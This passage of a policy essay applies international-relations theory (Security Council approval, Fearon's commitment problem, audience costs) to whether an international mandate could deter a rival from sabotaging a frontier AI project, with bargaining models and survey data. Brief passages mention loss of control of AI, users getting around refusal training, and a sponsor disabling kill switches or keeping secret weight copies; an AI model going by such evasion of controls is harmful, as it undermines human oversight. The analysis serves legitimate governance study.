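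Thompson also compares his explanation with the more common view that approval works by making an action legitimate. He read 325 pages of speeches from four Council debates on the crisis and found only one that approvingly called the Council or its resolutions legitimate. Speakers much more often described the Council as the voice of the international community. He admits this test isn't decisive, and ordinary citizens may care about legitimacy more than diplomats do. But if he is right, governments responded to who had agreed and what the United States had given up, and the legal status of the decision had little effect of its own.

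### From the use of force to an AI project

Thompson limits his study to military intervention and suggests that others test the argument on economic and diplomatic coercion. An AI project is none of these, so applying his argument to one is an inference.

Delay might signal intentions even more strongly for AI than it did in the Gulf. If the United States and China are only months apart, a sponsor that waited four months for a vote could lose much of its lead. A government seeking dominance would find that very hard to accept, while one that mainly wanted medical and economic benefits might tolerate it. But the delay would have to stop development, because a sponsor that kept training during the negotiations would give up nothing.

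The body might also teach governments more about AI than about war. Thompson assumes that leaders understand the consequences of a military policy and are unsure only of the other state's intentions. Few leaders understand a frontier AI project that well. A body with its own technical experts could give them new information about the risk of losing control, which the running example fixes at 0.05.

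Other differences weaken the argument. American restraint in the Gulf was easy to see, since ships passed through the blockade and the army stopped short of Baghdad. A rival can't see whether an AI project is obeying a computing limit without inspections. The war also had a limited aim, the restoration of Kuwait, and other states could tell when the United States had achieved it, whereas a superintelligence would have no natural stopping point.

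An AI project also differs from a single use of force in duration, because a rival would have to live with the finished system for years. Thompson says that his argument concerns signaling and that commitment problems matter less in a single use of force. He adds that international organizations usually can't hold powerful states to their commitments, and gives the American decision to abandon the UN route before the 2003 Iraq war as an example.

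Thompson's signal is also meant for third parties rather than the target. Security Council approval did not convince Iraq that American intentions were benign. A rival that expects the sponsor's AI to be used against it is in some ways more like Iraq than Egypt. The best comparison is probably the Soviet Union, another great power that feared a permanent American presence in the Gulf but was not under attack. The Soviets were persuaded, but the United States was not about to acquire the means to disarm them.

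### How the rival itself voted

A rival that sits on the authorizing body and votes for the mandate learns nothing from its own vote, because it already knew its own opinion, though other states would learn something from it. Anything the rival itself learns comes from the negotiations before the vote. The Soviet Union supported the Gulf resolutions after it had obtained delays and narrower wording, and those concessions were its evidence of American restraint.

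A yes vote does not prove that a rival accepts the project. Thompson reports evidence that France and China backed the resolution on enforcing the embargo partly to stall and to limit the use of force. A rival might similarly vote for a mandate because its terms would slow the project, and still prepare to sabotage it.

An abstention is harder to interpret. If a rival with a veto abstains, it has probably already decided to tolerate the project, or it thinks blocking the mandate would do it too much harm. It can still learn from the other members if they know something it doesn't.

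An outvoted rival learns the most from a mandate, unless the majority was already on the sponsor's side. If the sponsor's allies supplied the votes, the rival might assume that nine in ten hostile sponsors would also have won a mandate, and its estimate of the probability that this sponsor is hostile would fall only to 0.28. Yes votes from neutral states or the rival's own allies would be better evidence, but these could also mislead, because sponsors can buy votes. The American secretary of state, James Baker, spent much of November 1990 offering concessions and side payments to win support for the resolution authorizing force against Iraq.

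A body diverse enough to convince a rival may also be difficult to create. *International Cooperation, Information Transmission, and Delegation* presents a formal model in which states delegate to an international organization only if their preferences are already fairly close and they have little uncertainty about one another. Rivals in AI have very different preferences and are highly uncertain about one another, so they would be among the least likely to set up a body whose judgment could inform them.

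### What has moved governments so far

The available evidence on AI comes from talks about limits rather than mandates. The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI risks in Geneva in 2024. American participants told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that the Chinese delegation dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to US export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser at the time of the talks, told the newspaper that China naturally regards any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

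Sullivan's account deserves some caution because he was describing another government's motives. But it fits the cheap-talk argument, which would predict that China would discount a proposal from a sender with an obvious interest in holding China back. It is weaker evidence of how China would respond to terms from a more diverse body. Despite the distrust, the two governments agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

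The Trump administration initially showed little interest in continuing the talks. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. The Los Angeles Times reported that shared alarm over the model led officials to explore an emergency channel before Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May, where the two governments agreed to new talks. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva meeting for the State Department, said Mythos impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair".

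This sequence supports the realist claim that attention follows capability, since one powerful model moved both governments within weeks after two years of arguments about risk had achieved little. But Mythos was an American model, so fear of a rival's power can't explain why the United States was also alarmed. Concern about misuse or loss of control must have played a part. The planned visit to Beijing also gave officials a reason to look for something to agree on, which makes it difficult to say how much effect Mythos had by itself.

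American officials have shown more interest in information than in formal promises. Jeannette Chu, a former US export control official in Beijing, valued the talks because they gave the United States "visibility into where China is going" (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). She added that dialogue could help the United States understand and even exploit Chinese vulnerabilities, a motive that would make China suspicious. By September, senior American officials doubted that anyone could credibly verify or enforce an agreement with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington*.

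Nobody in these talks offered a mandate for a particular project, so the governments' reactions can't show whether China would have been less alarmed by Mythos if an international body had approved it, or whether the United States would have treated an authorized Chinese model differently. A fair comparison would need projects of similar capability, some with a mandate and some without.

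## Why sincere promises may not reassure, and what could bind a project

Suppose the rival becomes certain that the sponsor means well and puts the chance of deliberate hostile use at zero. In the running example, P falls to 0.05, which is the chance of loss of control. An attack would then avert only 2.5 units of expected harm at a cost of 12, so the rival would leave the project alone.

But even a well-meaning sponsor would be much stronger once it had the finished system, and it would still bargain with the rival over trade, territory and allies. If the rival is sure to lose 30 units in those negotiations, the expected harm is again 35 and an attack averts 17.5, as in the base case. More trust can't remove the 30 units, because the rival would lose them even to a sponsor that meant it no harm.

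Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives the standard account of this commitment problem. In his model of preventive war, both states know each other's motives, which never change, and both would prefer to avoid the costs of fighting. War can still break out because the rising state will have a reason to break today's bargain once it is stronger, and nobody can stop it. The declining state attacks because "it fears the peace it will have to accept" later.

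Fearon illustrates the problem with 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia could have promised not to endanger Austria-Hungary by pushing too hard in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks this promise was too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. Once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to accept a more aggressive Russian policy, and Russia would have been drawn to pursue one whatever its motives. He doubts that this fear alone caused the war, since German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would back down, but it made them more willing to risk war.

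### How large a shift in power leads to an attack

In a small version of Fearon's model, the sponsor and the rival divide a prize worth 1 in every period, forever. The prize stands for everything they dispute. Both value a gain in the next period at 0.9 of the same gain now, so holding the whole prize forever is worth 10 now. If they fight, the winner keeps the prize for good. The rival's chance of winning is 0.5 now and 0.5 − Δ from the next period on, when the sponsor has its AI. The rival loses 1 by fighting, win or lose, so fighting now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to it.

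The value of waiting depends on two assumptions. In the first period, the most the sponsor can give the rival is the whole prize, worth 1. From the second period on, the sponsor makes the demands and leaves the rival only what it could get by fighting, which is 10 × (0.5 − Δ) − 1, or 4 − 10Δ. Discounted by one period, that is 3.6 − 9Δ. The rival therefore fights now if

4 > 4.6 − 9Δ

which means if Δ is more than about 0.07. The model also assumes that the project is certain to succeed, that power shifts only once, that both states agree on all the numbers, and that they care only about average outcomes. It leaves out loss of control.

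The attack is wasteful. A permanent split that gave the sponsor 55 percent of the prize and the rival 45 percent would be worth 5.5 to the sponsor and 4.5 to the rival, more than either expects from a fight. But if Δ is 0.30, fighting later is worth only 1 to the rival, the same as getting 10 percent of the prize in every period. A sponsor that had promised 45 percent could then offer 10 percent, and the rival could do no better than accept.

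Now suppose that other states would punish an attack on an authorized project, which lowers the value of attacking now by 1 but doesn't change the value of attacking later. Attacking now is then worth 3, and the rival attacks only if Δ is more than about 0.18. The mandate therefore protects projects that the rival expects to shift power by between 0.07 and 0.18. The rival would not have attacked over a smaller shift even without the mandate, and it still attacks over a larger one.

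| Expected shift in power (Δ) | Value of waiting | Extra cost needed to prevent an attack now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.15 | None |
| 0.10 | 3.70 | 0.3 |
| 0.20 | 2.80 | 1.2 |
| 0.30 | 1.90 | 2.1 |
| 0.40 | 1.00 | 3.0 |

On this model, a mandate that protected the project only during construction would prevent more attacks than one that also protected the finished system. If states would punish later attacks too, the threshold would rise only to about 0.08. A permanent penalty makes the rival's threats less useful in every future negotiation, so the sponsor can leave the rival with less, which gives the rival more reason to act early.

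The first-period assumption is generous, because few sponsors would hand over everything in dispute while building their data centers. If the sponsor gave the rival only half the prize in the first period, the threshold would fall to about 0.01 without the mandate and 0.12 with it.

The assumption about later periods is harsh. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) derives a more general condition, in which the rising state can credibly promise everything except what it could secure by fighting. If fighting also costs the sponsor 1, it can secure 4 + 10Δ after the shift, which leaves up to 6 − 10Δ for the rival. Waiting is then worth up to 6.4 − 9Δ to the rival, which attacks only if Δ is more than about 0.27. The rival could therefore tolerate a shift four times as large if an institution gave it a strong position in later negotiations, provided the sponsor still respected the institution.

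Powell shows that preventive wars, wars started to gain the advantage of striking first, and some wars over strategic territory have the same cause. In each, power shifts by more in one period than the states would save by not fighting. The speed of the shift therefore matters as well as its size.

Nobody knows how large Δ would be for a frontier AI project. Fearon argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work people can) will not end mutual nuclear vulnerability. If he is right, the shift may be small enough for a modest legal penalty to matter. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies his 1995 argument to superintelligence and is more pessimistic, identifying commitment problems as the main contributor to a significant risk of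 war.

### Why the sponsor's reputation may not be enough

States often keep promises because they expect to need one another's trust later. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study how a United States that had gained overwhelming power through AI could convince adversaries that it would not use that power to threaten their survival. They find reputation a weak basis for that assurance. A state that powerful has less to fear from other states' disapproval, so an aggressive government could keep its word until it was ahead and then break it.

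Large fines have a similar weakness. If AI multiplies the size of the sponsor's economy, a sum that would be ruinous today could become trivial. Patell and Guest expect that losing its reputation would still do the sponsor some harm, since a country might prefer prospering in peace to ruling the world as a tyrant. But they think this harm would probably be too small to make a promise credible on its own.

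Their conclusion is less bleak when the adversary doubts that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, that the United States will gain it first, or that it will last. In the bargaining model, a one-in-three chance of a shift of 0.30 has the same effect as a certain shift of 0.10. A legal penalty of 1 would be enough to prevent an attack in that case, but not if the shift of 0.30 were certain.

For harder cases, Patell and Guest look for steps that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to exploit its advantage. They follow Fearon's suggestion that a rising state can avoid an attack by limiting its new strength or giving some of it away. In classical balance-of-power politics, governments expected a state that gained territory to let them make compensating gains, and it sometimes did.

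### Shared control and off-switches

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organization Forethought, gives a detailed plan for sharing control. It proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the international organization that built and owned a global satellite communications system. The founding members would be the United States and eight allies: Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Half the data centers would be in the United States and half in the other founding countries, and every founding government would have access to kill switches. The project would encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, and at least six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them.

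Forethought explains that the switches and divided weights guard against an American attempt to seize the data centers once AGI exists. In the bargaining model, these safeguards make Δ smaller, because the United States could not count on the system in a confrontation its partners opposed. But they reassure the partners much more than they reassure China. The plan would encourage China to join as a non-founding member, where it would have neither a switch nor a piece of the weights. China would have to hope that Germany or Japan refused to go along with an American plan to coerce it.

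The voting rules would not give China a veto either. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. The United States would hold 52 percent and the other founders 15 percent, so together they would have just enough to decide without anyone else.

A sponsor that was already ahead might also escape these controls. It could keep an unencrypted copy of the weights, disconnect the kill switches, or use the system to design a successor in a secret data center. Kill switches would also do nothing about weapons the AI had already helped invent. Patell and Guest raise this problem for any limit on AI systems, since the results of ordinary research can have military uses.

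They also discuss keeping AI chips in escrow. The United States would place many of its chips in a country over which it had little control and use them remotely for ordinary work. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips, leaving the United States with less power after the breach. The United States could try to retake them by force, but the host might destroy them at the first sign of an attack on anyone. To attack another country, the United States would then have to strike the host at the same time, which is harder than striking that country alone.

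The amount in escrow would have to grow as chips became cheaper and more plentiful. The arrangement would also need to last, because if the chips were due back on a fixed date, an aggressive government would know how long to wait.

Foreign staff could give other countries a smaller amount of control. Forethought mentions foreign talent mainly as leverage, since governments could threaten to ban their citizens from working on an American project. If the sponsor depended on engineers from rival or neutral states, their departure would slow the project. This leverage would disappear in an intelligence recursion, when AI systems would do the research without those engineers.

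Another option is to put the controls in the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a tamper-proof enclosure with a processor that can enforce rules on how the chip behaves. The power to change the rules could belong to the chip's owner alone or to a quorum of states. If the quorum needed the rival's consent, the rival would have a veto without hosting a data center. But early versions may be less secure and support only simple rules, and a determined sponsor could try to make chips without the device.

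*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) distinguishes guarantees of a balance of power from guarantees of sovereignty. In the bargaining model, a balance-of-power guarantee keeps Δ small, whereas a sovereignty guarantee would let the sponsor pull ahead but restrict what it did with its lead. The rival would have to trust a sovereignty guarantee for as long as the lead lasted.

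Controls within the sponsor's own government are weaker still. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes a board with binding authority over an American AGI project and formal rules for pausing it. These could make an accident less likely, but the government that created the board could abolish it. She wants the project's leaders to plan for an advantage that leaves adversaries sovereign and doesn't provoke retaliation. She admits that this may be impossible, in which case she would put diplomacy first.

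### Limits in stages

If power shifts slowly enough, the rival may never find it worthwhile to attack. In the model, a single shift of 0.30 provokes an attack, but five shifts of 0.06 in successive periods do not. To keep the peace, the rival has to receive 94 percent of the prize in the first period, falling to 70 percent in the fifth. After that, it gets 10 percent, the same as after a single large shift. A slower project therefore prevents the attack only if the sponsor makes large concessions during the shift.

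An authorizing body could create such stages by capping the system's capabilities and requiring a new decision before each increase. Forethought's plan would instead require members to get the organization's approval before training a model with more than 10²⁷ computing operations outside the project. They would also have to accept oversight to check that the model couldn't do much to automate AI research. The project would follow a safety policy that needed two-thirds of the votes. The founders could therefore set the project's pace among themselves, and the limits on everyone else would help preserve its lead.

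A sponsor could escape staged limits by moving through several stages before anyone reacted. If a recursion compressed the five shifts into one period, the rival would face the full 0.30 at once. The limits would also be hard to apply to particular dangers, because military capabilities may emerge as AI becomes generally more capable. Patell and Guest note that developers would have to deliberately remove or suppress those capabilities.

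A developer could instead train the system to refuse requests to attack other countries. But users have repeatedly found ways around such refusals, and anyone with access to a model's weights can cheaply undo the training. A system that refused these requests might still help build a successor that would carry them out.

### Shares in the gains

Benefit-sharing doesn't change the sponsor's power, but it gives the rival more to lose from an attack. Suppose the rival receives the whole prize in the first period and a guaranteed share afterward. It prefers not to attack if that share is at least a third, since 1 + 9 × ⅓ = 4, the payoff from attacking. If a mandate lowers that payoff by 1, the share can be as low as 22 percent. These thresholds hold however large the shift in power is, but only if the sponsor can't take the share back.

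Forethought relies heavily on benefits to reassure outsiders. Countries that agree not to train frontier models would be "in good standing" and would get cheap access to the project's AI, trade in AI products, some equity and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Forethought wants them to gain enough that they have less reason to steal model weights, race or engage in brinkmanship.

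The plan reserves 10 percent of the equity for these countries, half of it split equally and half by population. China has about 17 percent of the world's people, so it would receive roughly 1 percent. That is far less than a third, although China could buy more, and equity in the project is not the same as a share of everything the two states dispute. The founders could also vote that China was no longer in good standing, which would end its benefits and exclude it from AI-related trade. A benefit that the founders can withdraw gives them power over the recipient, so it may not reassure a rival that already fears dependence.

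Other plans have similar weaknesses. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a consortium that would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. It would distribute the benefits, and its members would enforce a moratorium everywhere else. A rival that joined would have a better claim to the benefits than an outsider, but it would still rely on the consortium to honor that claim. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* favors international investment in an AI company within a framework set by a government. That government could change the framework or take over the company once the system was powerful enough.

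Benefits that the rival already holds are more secure. A sponsor can stop paying dividends, but it can't easily recover chips, power plants or medical technology it has already delivered to another country. Chips would also make Δ smaller by strengthening the rival's own AI program, so transferring them resembles the territorial compensation that Fearon describes. But the sponsor might not accept a smaller lead if it feared that the rival would build something dangerous. Barnett and Scher list benefit-sharing and credible promises of non-aggression as open research questions for moving from mutual threats of sabotage to an agreement.

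### Do leading states bind themselves?

G. John Ikenberry, a political scientist at Princeton, argues in *After Victory* (2001) that leading states sometimes accept limits on their power. He studied the settlements after the major wars that ended in 1815, 1918 and 1945. In his account, a victor can dominate weaker states, abandon them, or win their acceptance of a postwar order by tying itself to institutions that restrict how it uses its power. The weaker states get a voice and some protection from domination. The leader spends less on coercion and gets rules that may still benefit it after its power declines.

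Ikenberry's strongest case is the United States after 1945, which tied itself to Western Europe through NATO and joined the economic institutions designed at Bretton Woods. He thinks democracies can make such commitments more credibly than other states, because foreign governments can watch their debates and lobby their officials.

Realists reply that such bonds last only while the balance of power supports them. On this view, the United States accepted limits after 1945 because it needed allies against the Soviet Union, and it could drop any limit that became too burdensome. In 1971 it broke a central commitment of the Bretton Woods system when it stopped converting foreign governments' dollars into gold, and its allies could not prevent this. NATO is harder for realists to explain, because it outlasted the Soviet threat it was created to counter.

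Ikenberry's argument applies to AI only if the sponsor expects its lead to fade. In his account, leading states give up some freedom of action while they are strong so that favorable rules will outlast their strength. A sponsor that expected superintelligence to make its lead permanent would have no such reason to bind itself. The Western European governments also shared an enemy with the United States. The Soviet Union, whose position was closer to an AI rival's, did not regard American membership of NATO as a restraint on American power.

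### What the legal form adds to the terms

Most of these terms do not need a mandate. The sponsor could put chips abroad under a commercial contract or hand over a kill switch in a private agreement. The table separates the effect of the terms from the effect of the legal form. It uses the original bargaining model and treats the legal effect as a penalty of 1 for attacking now.

| Terms | No legal penalty | Legal penalty of 1 |
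|---|---|---|
| None (Δ = 0.30) | Attack (4 > 1.90) | Attack (3 > 1.90) |
| Terms halve the shift (Δ = 0.15) | Attack (4 > 3.25) | No attack (3 < 3.25) |
| Terms cut the shift to 0.05 | No attack (4 < 4.15) | No attack (3 < 4.15) |

The legal penalty changes the outcome only in the middle row. If a rival left such a project alone, both the mandate and the terms would deserve credit. The mandate would not be enough by itself, because the same penalty fails to deter a rival when Δ is 0.30.

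A legal agreement can also settle who may use a kill switch and on what grounds. A rival that shuts down a foreign data center without an agreement is committing sabotage, and the sponsor may retaliate. Under an agreement, the rival may be exercising a right that the sponsor has already accepted, which could make the switch much more useful in a crisis. A sponsor that was far ahead might still retaliate.

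If the sponsor renounced the mandate after finishing its system, its promise to respect other states' sovereignty would depend on its goodwill, and so would the rival's votes and dividends. But any chips in the rival's territory would still be there, and a kill switch would still work unless the sponsor had found a way around it.

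## Public opinion and the political cost of attacking or backing down

The legal penalty in the bargaining model depends on someone punishing a rival for attacking an authorized project. The rival's own citizens might do some of this by turning against a leader who attacked a project that an international body had approved. A mandate could also help a leader who regrets threatening the project to back down, because accepting an international decision looks better than giving in to the sponsor.

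These two effects change different parts of the rival's decision, although both seem to favor peace. Opposition to an attack raises C, the cost of attacking. A respectable excuse for dropping a threat lowers K, the rival's cost when the sponsor defies its threat. A mandate that did both could leave its project facing fewer attacks but more threats.

### How audience costs work

Fearon set out the theory of audience costs in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994). He models a crisis as a war of attrition, in which each leader chooses at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down incurs audience costs, which grow as the public confrontation goes on.

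Fearon's term "audience cost" covers only the additional unpopularity a leader faces for making a threat or a show of force before conceding. It excludes the unpopularity of conceding something valuable, which the leader would face anyway. Suppose a president quietly tolerates a rival's AI project and loses some support for it. If the president had vowed on television that the data centers would never be switched on before tolerating the project, the additional loss of support would be the audience cost.

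In Fearon's account, this added penalty for backing down makes threats more believable, because a leader who didn't mean to fight would hesitate to risk it. It can also lock leaders in, so that one who would not originally have fought over the issue now prefers fighting to a humiliating retreat. If both leaders lock themselves in before either learns how determined the other is, they can end up in a war that neither wanted. By analogy, a sponsor that had campaigned for months to win a mandate might find it embarrassing to shut the project down under threat. This is another reason to expect a mandate to lower π, the chance that the sponsor yields.

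### Evidence from surveys and from past crises

The first direct evidence came from Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*. He asked Americans to judge a president's response when one country sent its army to take over a neighbor. In one version the president stayed out. In another the president threatened to push the invaders back and then did nothing. The invasion and the American inaction were the same in both, but disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat. This extra disapproval was larger when the president had escalated further before backing down, and it was especially evident among politically active citizens. Tomz also found some preliminary evidence that people objected because they cared about the country's or the leader's international reputation.

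This comparison leaves out what would happen to a president who carried out the threat. Trager and Lynn Vavreck raise this problem in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*. They ran two large survey experiments that measured presidential approval after every outcome of a crisis, including war. If a rival's leader would lose 16 points of approval by backing down and 20 by attacking, the leader has no political reason to attack, even if the audience cost is real.

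Audience costs seem to apply even to a president whose supporters might forgive a bluff or whose threats might not be taken literally. *Is There a Trump Effect?* (Evers, Fisher and Schaaf, 2019) found that Republican and Democratic voters imposed equal audience costs on Donald Trump.

The historical record is much less favorable to the theory. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, reviewed international crises since 1945 and found hardly any in which audience costs played a significant part. They give four reasons. Leaders avoid threats that would commit them unambiguously. Citizens care more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches what the leader said. Citizens also care about national honor whether or not anyone made a threat. And authoritarian targets don't seem to follow the reasoning that is supposed to make a democracy's threats believable.

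Much of their argument concerns the vagueness of threats. They cite an older study of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who found no case in which a threat committed a state to something it wasn't already committed to. Warnings of "grave consequences" were far more common than threats of specific military action, and leaders who issued a clear ultimatum had almost always already decided to fight. According to the encyclopedia article *Audience cost*, Marc Trachtenberg's *Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis* (2012) examined a dozen great-power crises and found no evidence of the mechanism.

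Defenders of the theory reply that if audience costs are large, sensible leaders will avoid bluffs that might incur them, so historians will rarely observe those costs. Snyder and Borghard agree that leaders avoid reckless bluffs, but they think the main reason is that an empty threat is bad policy. The surveys and the histories could both be right, because respondents disapprove when a scenario leaves no doubt that the president broke a promise, and real presidents seldom make promises that clear.

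MAIM's supporters want governments to announce the escalation ladder in advance and tie their threats to a recursion. A rival that followed this advice would give its citizens something definite to hold it to. But Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public with dovish views punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. Most citizens may have no strong opinion about another country's training run, and a leader who dropped the matter would then face little punishment, with or without a mandate.

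### Approval of an attack and approval of its target

International approval can increase public support for a war. *Let's Get a Second Opinion* (Grieco et al., 2011) reports a survey experiment on a hypothetical American intervention in East Timor. Endorsement by an international institution raised support, especially among people who valued such institutions and had little confidence in the president. Terrence Chapman and Dan Reiter compared past crises and found that the usual rise in a president's approval was as much as nine points larger when the Security Council backed the United States.

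Chapman explains the effect in *Securing Approval* (2011). Ordinary citizens know little about foreign policy and suspect that their leaders exaggerate the case for war, so they look for a second opinion from someone who doesn't share the leader's biases. As in Thompson's argument about foreign governments, they learn more when a usually reluctant body approves than when the leader's friends do, and they learn very little when a hostile body refuses. Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz have run experiments on the same question. Approval might also work in other ways, such as by suggesting that other countries will share the burden or by making citizens feel obliged to support a collective decision.

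All of this research concerns approval of an attack, whereas a mandate approves the AI project that the rival wants to attack. A strike on an American or Chinese data center would lack Security Council approval with or without a mandate, because the sponsor would veto it. The experiments compare wars that have international backing with wars that don't, and the strike would belong to the second group in either case. The measured effect therefore can't be used to estimate how much a mandate would add to C.

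Citizens would learn from a mandate that other governments had looked at the project and accepted it. Chapman's reasoning suggests that approval by Japan and Britain would give Chinese citizens little reason to think an American project safe. If Pakistan and Russia had also voted for it, Chinese citizens might wonder why their own government wanted to sabotage it.

Some experiments do vary the target. In *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2013), Tomz and Jessica Weeks asked American and British respondents whether their country should attack the nuclear facilities of a state that was developing nuclear weapons. Support was substantially lower when the state was a democracy, mainly because respondents felt less threatened by a democracy and thought it less moral to attack one. Chinese respondents have been similarly reluctant to use force against democracies. So facts about the owner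 of a dangerous program can change how people judge a preventive strike. A mandate might also reduce support for a strike by making the project seem less threatening and an attack on it less moral.

But regime type is different from legal status. Nobody seems to have run the closest test of legal status, in which two groups would read about identical nuclear programs and only one would learn that the program complies with its owner's legal duties. An AI version would be just as simple. Every respondent would read that a foreign project was about to finish a system that could threaten their country, and half would also read that an international body had approved it and which states had voted yes. Until somebody does this, we can only guess how large the public reaction would be.

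In the running example, the amount of domestic opposition needed to stop an attack depends on how much the mandate also lowers P. If it has lowered P to 0.25, an attack averts 12.5 units of harm at a cost of 12, so opposition worth slightly more than half a unit is enough. If P stays at 0.35, the opposition has to be worth more than 5.5 units.

Citizens might also punish a leader who publicly promised to respect the mandate and then used force. Han and Fu, in *Reducing Audience Costs from Backing Down or Backing In*, call the penalties for breaking a promise of restraint Type II audience costs and say that research on China has often overlooked them. American experiments have given conflicting results on whether voters punish leaders this way. If citizens do, a mandate would protect most against a rival that had voted for it. That rival was probably among the least likely to attack anyway,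 although a government can vote yes for tactical reasons.

### Excuses for backing down

Leaders who want to back down from a threat they have made can justify it in many ways. Snyder and Borghard list several, again drawing on Snyder and Diesing. The last column of the table applies them to an AI project by analogy.

| Excuse | Historical example | What a mandate could supply |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent's action isn't the kind the threat covered | The missiles are not offensive | The project is supervised, so it isn't a bid for dominance |
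| Concessions elsewhere removed the need to act | Germany received part of Cameroon in exchange for Morocco | The sponsor has promised a share of the gains |
| The leader is deferring to neutral parties | Anthony Eden deferred to Dwight Eisenhower over Suez | Neutral states voted for the project |
| The change followed rules and nobody was under duress | The Saar held a plebiscite | An international body approved the project under its own procedure |
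| The leader has already carried out the threat cheaply | A boycott of the opponent's Olympics | Nothing |

A mandate could therefore help with most of them. But the length of the list also makes the mandate less important, because a leader who lacks one excuse can usually find another. Without any international vote, a rival could say that its warnings had slowed the project or that it was increasing its own defense budget.

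Survey experiments in Asia have tested some of these excuses. In *Can China Back Down?* (2017), Quek and Johnston presented Chinese respondents with a hypothetical conflict between China and Japan in which China's leaders made concessions. Approval was higher when the leaders accepted United Nations mediation than when they conceded without a justification. It was also higher when they threatened economic sanctions instead of force, appealed to China's identity as a peaceful nation, or pointed to the economic costs of war.

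American military threats did not make the Chinese public more willing to accept backing down, and Quek and Johnston warn that such threats may make the public more hostile. If a sponsor won a mandate and then sent warships to defend its data centers, it could undo much of the political cover the mandate gave the rival. The same might happen if the Chinese public saw the authorizing body as an instrument of American pressure.

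Nguyen Cao (2025) reports fuller numbers from Japan in *To war or not to war*. In December 2021 he asked 1,905 voters to imagine that China had occupied part of the disputed Senkaku Islands, and that the Japanese government had taken a tough stance and then backed down. Five groups each read an explanation for backing down, and a control group read none. Respondents then rated the government on a five-point scale.

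| Government's explanation | Approval | Average rating (−2 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | −0.52 |
| China would impose economic sanctions | 22% | −0.45 |
| The United Nations would mediate | 35% | −0.14 |
| China was threatening war | 36% | −0.17 |
| Retaking the territory would cause heavy casualties | 38% | −0.07 |
| Japan would take China to an international court | 42% | 0.08 |

Only the explanation about economic sanctions made no clear difference to the government's approval. Citing international procedures raised approval a good deal, but even the best explanation left it short of a majority. Citing fear of war helped about as much as citing the United Nations.

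Public approval of backing down seems to depend more on how much the country has lost than on the leader's justification. Nguyen Cao compares his results with an earlier Japanese experiment by Shoko Kohama, Quek and Atsushi Tago, in which Japan had not lost any territory. About 45 percent of their respondents approved of backing down without a justification, and about 60 percent approved when the United Nations mediated. Mediation raised approval by 14 or 15 points in both experiments, but it produced a majority only in the earlier one, where the crisis was milder. If this pattern held for AI, a mandate would be more likely to win majority approval for a leader who tolerated the construction of a data center than for one whose country had just lost its nuclear deterrent.

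In these experiments, however, nobody had ruled against Japan or China. Mediation still leaves room for a compromise, and a government that goes to court may expect to win. Nguyen Cao thinks the court's popularity partly reflects Japanese confidence in the country's legal case. A rival that accepts a mandate accepts a decision in the sponsor's favor, so a better comparison might be a government that loses in court and complies. Todd Allee and Paul Huth argue that leaders use international courts as political cover when they expect a strong domestic backlash for conceding in a negotiation. An authorizing body could offer similar cover if it let rivals file objections to the project. The rival's leader could then say that the dispute had moved to a proper forum, and might not have to concede anything for months.

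The sponsor can also make it easier for the rival to back down. Quek (2021) tests whether counterthreats, reassurance and normative framing can free an opponent to concede, and finds experimentally that they can reduce both public disapproval of backing down and the perceived damage to reputation. A sponsor that presented the mandate as a rule both countries would live under, and offered the rival the same procedure for its own projects, would combine reassurance with normative framing. Celebrating the vote as a victory over the rival would make retreat harder.

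### Whether an easier retreat invites bluffing

Suppose the rival threatened the project before the vote, and the mandate then lowers P to 0.25 and raises C to 17. An attack would now lose 4.5 units (12.5 − 17). Suppose also that 2 of the 8 units in K are the lost advantage of surprise, which the rival can't recover, and 6 are audience costs. If the sponsor refuses to yield, backing down costs the leader 6 and attacking costs 4.5, so the leader attacks, though a leader who had never made the threat would not. If the mandate also provides an excuse that reduces the audience costs from 6 to 2, the leader backs down. When audience costs would otherwise lead a rival to carry out its threat, an honorable way to back down could prevent a war.

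A rival that hasn't yet made a threat will also foresee that it could use this excuse to back down. In the running example, a mandate that lowers G to 25 and π to 0.2 makes threatening unattractive if audience costs, K, stay at 8 (5.0 < 6.4). If the mandate also cuts K to 4, threatening becomes attractive again (5.0 > 3.2). This happens once K falls below 6.25, a reduction of about 22%.

The sponsor will probably notice too. If it knows that the rival's leader can back down with little political damage, it has less reason to believe the threat or to yield. This is Fearon's argument about credibility in reverse. The table shows how likely the sponsor must be to yield for a threat to be worth making when G is 25.

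| Cost of a defied threat (K) | Threat pays if π is above |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.07 |

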